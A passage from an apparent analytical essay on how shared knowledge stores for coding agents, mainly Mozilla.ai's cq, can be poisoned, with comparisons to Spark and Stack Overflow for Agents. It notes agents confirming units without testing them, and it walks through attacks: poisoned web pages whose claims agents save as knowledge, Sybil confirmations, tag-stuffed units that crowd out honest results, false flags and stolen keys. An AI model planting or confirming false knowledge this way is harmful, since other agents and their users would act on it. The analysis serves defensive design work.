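In a real collection, where popular reports have many follow-ups, the attacker would need more pages, but a language model can write them for little money. *ClaimTrust*, an earlier system of this kind, also let documents lower one another's trust scores. Jia and colleagues left that feature out because an attacker could use it to lower the scores of legitimate reports.

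They suggest that authority could start only from a small set of verified authors. The attacker's follow-ups would then have no authority to pass on, and P would gain none until a verified author repeated its claim. An honest newcomer would also have to wait for a verified author to repeat their claim.

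## A knowledge store built for agents, compared with the record

Mozilla.ai's cq is a shared store of what agents have learned. Its designers tried to plan for poisoning in advance, whereas antivirus companies and package registries added many of their defences only after attacks. *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026) set out the design in March 2026 as a draft for discussion, and Mozilla.ai has since built part of it.

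### One unit's path to the public store

Agents save what they learn in cq as knowledge units, short records with a summary, an explanation and a recommended action. Wilson's main example is a unit about the payments company Stripe. According to the unit, when a program sends too many requests, Stripe's servers reply with code 200, which normally means success, instead of 429, the usual code for this error. The error appears only in the body of the reply, so the recommended action is to check the body every time.

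Under the plan, an agent that discovers this while debugging saves it to a private store on its own machine. A reviewer at the agent's company can approve it for the company's shared store. If agents at other companies find the same thing, the company can remove any confidential details and nominate the unit for the public store, and another reviewer decides whether to accept it. People who work alone can nominate a unit straight from their private store, so one fewer reviewer checks it.

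A planted claim could follow this path without the attacker opening a cq account. An agent reads a poisoned web page, accepts its claim and saves it as something it has learned. Everyone who handles the unit after that may be honest. The records would show who proposed and approved the unit, but the format has no standard field for what the agent had read. If agents at three companies all read the same page, their units would look like three separate discoveries. Wilson also wants public reviewers to merge similar nominations into one general unit that lists every contributing organisation, which would make circular confirmation look even more like independent support.

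Removal would be incomplete too. A company that nominates a unit keeps its own copy, so that it doesn't lose useful knowledge if the public reviewer rejects the unit. If somebody later finds that the public unit is false, the plan is to notify the organisations that contributed to it and let each decide what to do with its own copy. Wilson doesn't propose a similar notice for agents that have already read the unit and acted on it.

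### What the trust fields record

Wilson's Stripe unit comes with invented figures: 847 confirmations from 312 organisations and a confidence of 0.94. The record dates the first observation to January 2025, but Mozilla.ai started building the system in March 2026, according to its announcement, *cq*. Wilson also gives no evidence that Stripe's servers behave this way. The same claim appears in the announcement and in the project's design guide, *Architecture*, so an agent that looked it up could find three pages that agree.

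The number of organisations matters because one company can run hundreds of agents. Wilson suggests that three confirmations from three independent organisations might deserve more confidence than 800 from two. The record also names the person who approved each step. If nobody confirms a unit for 90 days, its confidence starts to fall.

Ninety days is a reasonable period for facts about software, which often stay true for months, but it offers little protection against poisoning. The malicious packages described earlier did their damage within hours, and an attacker could keep a planted unit from decaying with about four confirmations a year.

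The working version is much simpler than the plan. The table compares Wilson's proposal with *Schema*, the project's data format reference, as of November 2026.

| | Proposal | Working format |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmations | Number of confirmations and of organisations | Number of confirmations only |
| Confidence | A score, with no formula | Starts at 0.5; a confirmation adds 0.1 and a flag subtracts 0.15 |
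| Ageing | Confidence falls after 90 days without a confirmation | Date of the last confirmation, but no rule for decay |
| Approvals | Name and date for each step | Reviewer and date for each decision |

Confidence can't go above 1 or below 0, so a new unit reaches the maximum after five confirmations:

0.5 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.0

The next 842 confirmations would add nothing. This limits an attacker's gain from mass confirmation, because seven flags would bring any unit's score down to zero. But seven false flags would also zero the score of a true unit that hundreds of agents had confirmed, and four would be enough for a new one. Every score under these rules is a multiple of 0.05, so the 0.94 in Wilson's example could not occur.

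### Do confirming agents check the claim?

*cq Skill*, the instructions that agents load, tells them to confirm a unit "after verifying" it. But the confirmation contains only the unit's ID, so it doesn't show what the agent tested or whether it tested anything.

An agent could easily mistake a successful task for verification. Suppose an agent follows the Stripe advice and its program works. The program would almost certainly have worked anyway, because it may not hit the request limit for months. If the task succeeds 99% of the time when the claim is true and 95% of the time when it is false, each success multiplies the odds by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Starting from even odds, five independent successes give

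1.04⁵ ≈ 1.23 to 1

which means the claim is about 55% likely to be true. The working version would give it a confidence of 1.0.

Malicious advice can pass the same test. An agent that got a good landing page from AIR's skill could honestly have confirmed that the skill worked, even though the user's email address went to AIR.

The designers reply that "knowledge earns trust through use, not authority", and that agreement among agents working on different codebases is worth more than one model's guess. They are right about claims that agents can find to be false by using them. For example, if a unit recommends a function that doesn't exist, the first agent to try it gets an error message and can flag the unit.

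Confirmation works less well for warnings, and cq exists largely to share warnings. Another of Wilson's examples is a warning that a version of the graphics library Three.js lacks a certain shape, with advice to use a cylinder instead. The cylinder works whether or not the warning is true, so an agent can check the warning only by trying the missing shape, which is the work the unit was meant to save. An agent that confirms the warning without testing it gets the full benefit of the store but adds no evidence about whether the warning is true.

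Agents don't seem inclined to test what they read either, as Salesforce found with planted documents. In cq, an agent also receives a unit's confidence score along with the claim, whereas PhishTank hid the running vote tally from users until they had voted.

An agent that discovers the same problem without having read the unit provides much better evidence than one that followed the unit's advice. Under the plan, cq looks for an existing unit before an agent proposes something at the end of a session, to avoid duplicates. If the agent then confirms that unit, its independent discovery counts for 0.1, the same as a confirmation from an agent that followed the advice, which wastes the better evidence. Counting the two separately would be an easy improvement.

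### What a Sybil attacker would need

Five confirmations give a unit a perfect score, and the working format doesn't record who sent them. A server could limit each account to one confirmation per unit, since agents need a key to confirm anything. An attacker would then need five accounts, and Mozilla.ai's hosted service is open to anyone with a GitHub or Google login. CrowdSec, by comparison, requires reports from at least 50 engines with six months of accurate history.

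False confirmations could also push honest units out of an agent's search results. The working version calculates a unit's relevance as

0.55 × tag overlap + 0.15 × (language + framework + pattern)

Tag overlap is the number of tags that the search and the unit share, divided by the number of distinct tags across the two. Each of the other three terms is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. An independent review of the code from around March 2026, also titled *cq*, found that the program then ranked the results by relevance times confidence.

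In Wilson's example, the agent searches for "api", "payments" and "stripe", while the Stripe unit has the tags "api", "payments" and "error-handling". They share two of four tags. If the programming language also matches and the unit has a confidence of 1.0, its ranking score is

(0.55 × 0.5 + 0.15) × 1.0 = 0.425

An attacker can tag a planted unit with the words agents are likely to search for. Its score starts at (0.55 + 0.15) × 0.5 = 0.35 and rises to 0.49 after two false confirmations. A search returns five units by default, so five planted units with two confirmations each would fill the list and create an information monopoly. In a shared store, a reviewer would first have to approve the units and might notice five similar ones arriving together.

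The planned count of organisations would make this harder, but how much harder depends on what counts as an organisation. Wilson hasn't decided, and is considering options from ordinary logins to cryptographic credentials that tie an agent to its company. Even strict credentials would not stop an attacker who used real companies' agents. Malware like Shai-Hulud could steal those agents' cq keys. The hosted service's keys expire, which would at least limit how long a thief could use them.

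*Architecture* also proposes recording which family of models each confirming agent belongs to, so that a reader can see whether all the support came from one company's models. This would help with mistakes peculiar to one model. But models from different companies share mistakes too, such as the invented package names in Churilov's test, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, particularly when they have read the same text.

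Wilson also suggests making units easy to confirm but hard to propose, which would discourage attackers from flooding the store with new claims. But it would also make false confirmations easy, and an attacker who has already got one false unit accepted needs only those confirmations.

### Reputation, anomalies and financial stakes

The designers seem to have thought about patient attackers. *Architecture* says a contributor's reputation will not reduce the scrutiny of their units, so an attacker could not build up a good record and then get a lie past a less careful reviewer. This rule is stricter than those of many of the systems described earlier.

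However, an attacker could still exploit reputation. Wilson proposes that experienced contributors review units for companies' stores and that the most trusted review units for the public one. A patient attacker could earn the right to approve false units, or steal the credentials of someone who already has that right, as in LiteLLM's October compromise. Wilson bars people from reviewing their own units and would demote reviewers whose approved units attract many flags, but agents would already have read those units by the time they were flagged.

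The anomaly detection Wilson describes looks for organisations that contribute a disproportionate share of units. In existing communities such as PhishTank, the most useful members fit that description. An alarm based on volume would mostly flag them, and it could miss an attacker, who might need to plant only one unit.

Some similar systems propose financial stakes. A contributor puts down a deposit and loses it if the community rejects the contribution. Wilson's objection, which he calls "pay to pollute", is that a rich company could treat lost deposits as an advertising cost and fill the store with advice to use its own products. If G is what the company gains from a false unit, S the deposit and p the chance of losing it, then lying pays whenever

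G > p × S

If contributors must stake $1,000 on each unit, a company still profits from one that brings in $50,000 of sales, even if it is certain to lose the stake. A developer who shares a genuine discovery usually earns nothing from it, and would lose $20 on average if the community wrongly rejected 2% of true units. Stakes may therefore drive away honest contributors before they deter a company with a lot to gain. They would also let a rival cost an honest contributor money by raising false flags. Wilson would allow stakes only as a minor signal, ranked below independent confirmation and human review, and the working format has no field for them.

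### What a human reviewer can see

People often accept false or malicious material, as they did with AIR's skill and some Wikipedia hoaxes. A knowledge unit gives a reviewer even less evidence to check than an encyclopedia article does, because it is a few paragraphs of text with no standard place for logs or a test the reviewer could run.

Wilson acknowledges that reviewers judge only whether a unit looks correct, general and safe, which he calls "legitimacy". They cannot verify what the agent observed because they cannot reproduce the conditions in which it was working. The Stripe claim is at level 3 of the Verification Boundary because a reviewer cannot settle it from their own knowledge or the text of the unit. Wilson considers relying on legitimacy a pragmatic choice rather than a weakness, and notes that Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, apply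 the same standard to people.

The comparison is only partly fair. A Wikipedia editor can look up the source an article cites, and a Stack Overflow reader can see a comment explaining why an answer failed. In cq, an agent that flags a unit can add an explanation, but the server never shows it to other agents. Withholding the explanation may be a sensible precaution, because an attacker could hide instructions in it, but it leaves other agents with only a one-word reason such as "incorrect".

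Wilson also concedes more than he needs to. Anyone can install an old version of Three.js and see whether a shape is missing, even though outsiders can't reproduce a fault in a company's private systems. If proposers had to attach a short test wherever one was possible, reviewers could verify those units and mark the rest as unverified. Reviewers would need to run the tests in isolation, because a stranger's test could contain malicious code.

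Reviewing a million units at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for around 42 people. Wilson hopes to manage with small batches and volunteers who earn reviewing rights, but lists scale among the open problems. Automated filters would do some of the work, such as removing personal data and detecting hidden instructions, but they are unlikely to catch a false claim in ordinary prose.

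Still, cq requires human approval at the right point, when a unit moves into a shared store. *MAPLE-Guard*'s check mattered most at that same point, but that guard had known correct answers to learn from, which cq's reviewers lack.

Mozilla.ai has since added a check at an earlier stage. *First Line of Defense for cq* describes how a developer takes a quick look at the units an agent has drafted and clicks to approve them, which invites automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's decision over one's own. A framework by Lauren Mushro, a responsible-AI specialist at the Bank of Montreal, now sorts the drafts by whether they are clean, raise minor concerns or have serious problems, and offers a rewritten version of those with serious problems for the developer to approve. Mozilla.ai accepts that a checklist can't eliminate automation bias and that a developer close to a deadline may approve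 a unit without reading it.

This check mostly protects the contributor, for instance from publishing a password or the address of an internal server. It could also catch careless advice from an honest agent, but it would not stop a malicious contributor, who can approve their own draft whatever the check finds.

### What existed by late 2026

Mozilla.ai's hosted service was open by late May 2026. Its launch post, *cq exchange*, says any agent can search the public store but only Mozilla.ai can add to it. Users also get private stores. An August copy of the project's description, *cq*, still listed outside nominations and shared stores for organisations as future work on the hosted service, although a company can run its own server. The documentation available in November gives no sign that this had changed. One page, *Go SDK*, describes the public store as not yet available, probably because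 nobody had updated the page.

There seem to be no public reports of outside contributions to the public store or of poisoning in it. This is weak evidence of whether the planned safeguards would work, because outsiders have had no way to submit a false unit. With Mozilla.ai as its single trusted editor, the store is closer to published documentation than to a commons. It is well protected against strangers, but it depends on Mozilla.ai's accounts staying secure and its staff not copying a false claim from elsewhere.

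Companies that run their own server face a more immediate risk because their agents can already propose units. The March code review found that human approval worked there and that agents saw only approved units. It found none of the planned filters or identity checks in the code that handled new proposals. The reviewer was comparing cq with his own knowledge base, but the working format also supports the view that much of the plan has not been built.

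cq may have few users so far. The skills directory skills.sh lists 12 installations, but this is a minimum because most users probably install it in other ways. The project has about 1,100 stars on GitHub.

### Spark and Stack Overflow for Agents

Wilson considers Spark, which Tablan and colleagues presented in 2025, the existing system closest to cq. Spark's developer, Memco, seeded it with documentation and synthetic examples of agents at work. Coding agents search it, share what they learn and give feedback on what they find. Wilson criticises Spark for keeping all the knowledge with one vendor and for having no identity checks and no review before publication. He is describing a potential competitor, and he doesn't explain how Spark uses the feedback.

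Stack Overflow has gone further than Mozilla.ai in opening its store to outsiders. In June 2026, it launched a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, where agents can post questions, solutions and reusable designs (Stack Overflow, 2026).

| | cq's public store | Stack Overflow for Agents | Spark, as Wilson describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can add | Mozilla.ai | Agents that a person has registered under their own account | Coding agents |
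| Review before publication | Mozilla.ai's staff choose the units | The agent's owner, if the agent follows its instructions to ask | None |
| Feedback | Confirmations and flags that change a score | Votes, replies and reports of what worked | Feedback from agents |

Each agent's record on the site counts towards its owner's reputation. This should discourage carelessness among owners with years of good answers, but it would not deter someone using a new or stolen account. Review by the owner also offers no protection when the owner is the attacker.

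Stack Overflow's feedback is more informative than cq's. Agents report what worked, what they had to change and under which conditions, so a reader can see whether ten reports all came from the same setup. Stack Overflow also shows the range of results agents report instead of picking one official answer, which would suit claims that are true only in some versions of a program.

Contributors earn reputation by verifying other agents' posts rather than by writing their own. This rewards verification, which cq doesn't reward, but it also rewards agents for reporting success on easy posts they have hardly tested, much as PhishTank's voters could build a good record on easy cases. Stack Overflow could reduce this problem by giving more credit to agents that find faults that others then reproduce, but it doesn't explain in its announcement how it judges whether a verification is genuine.
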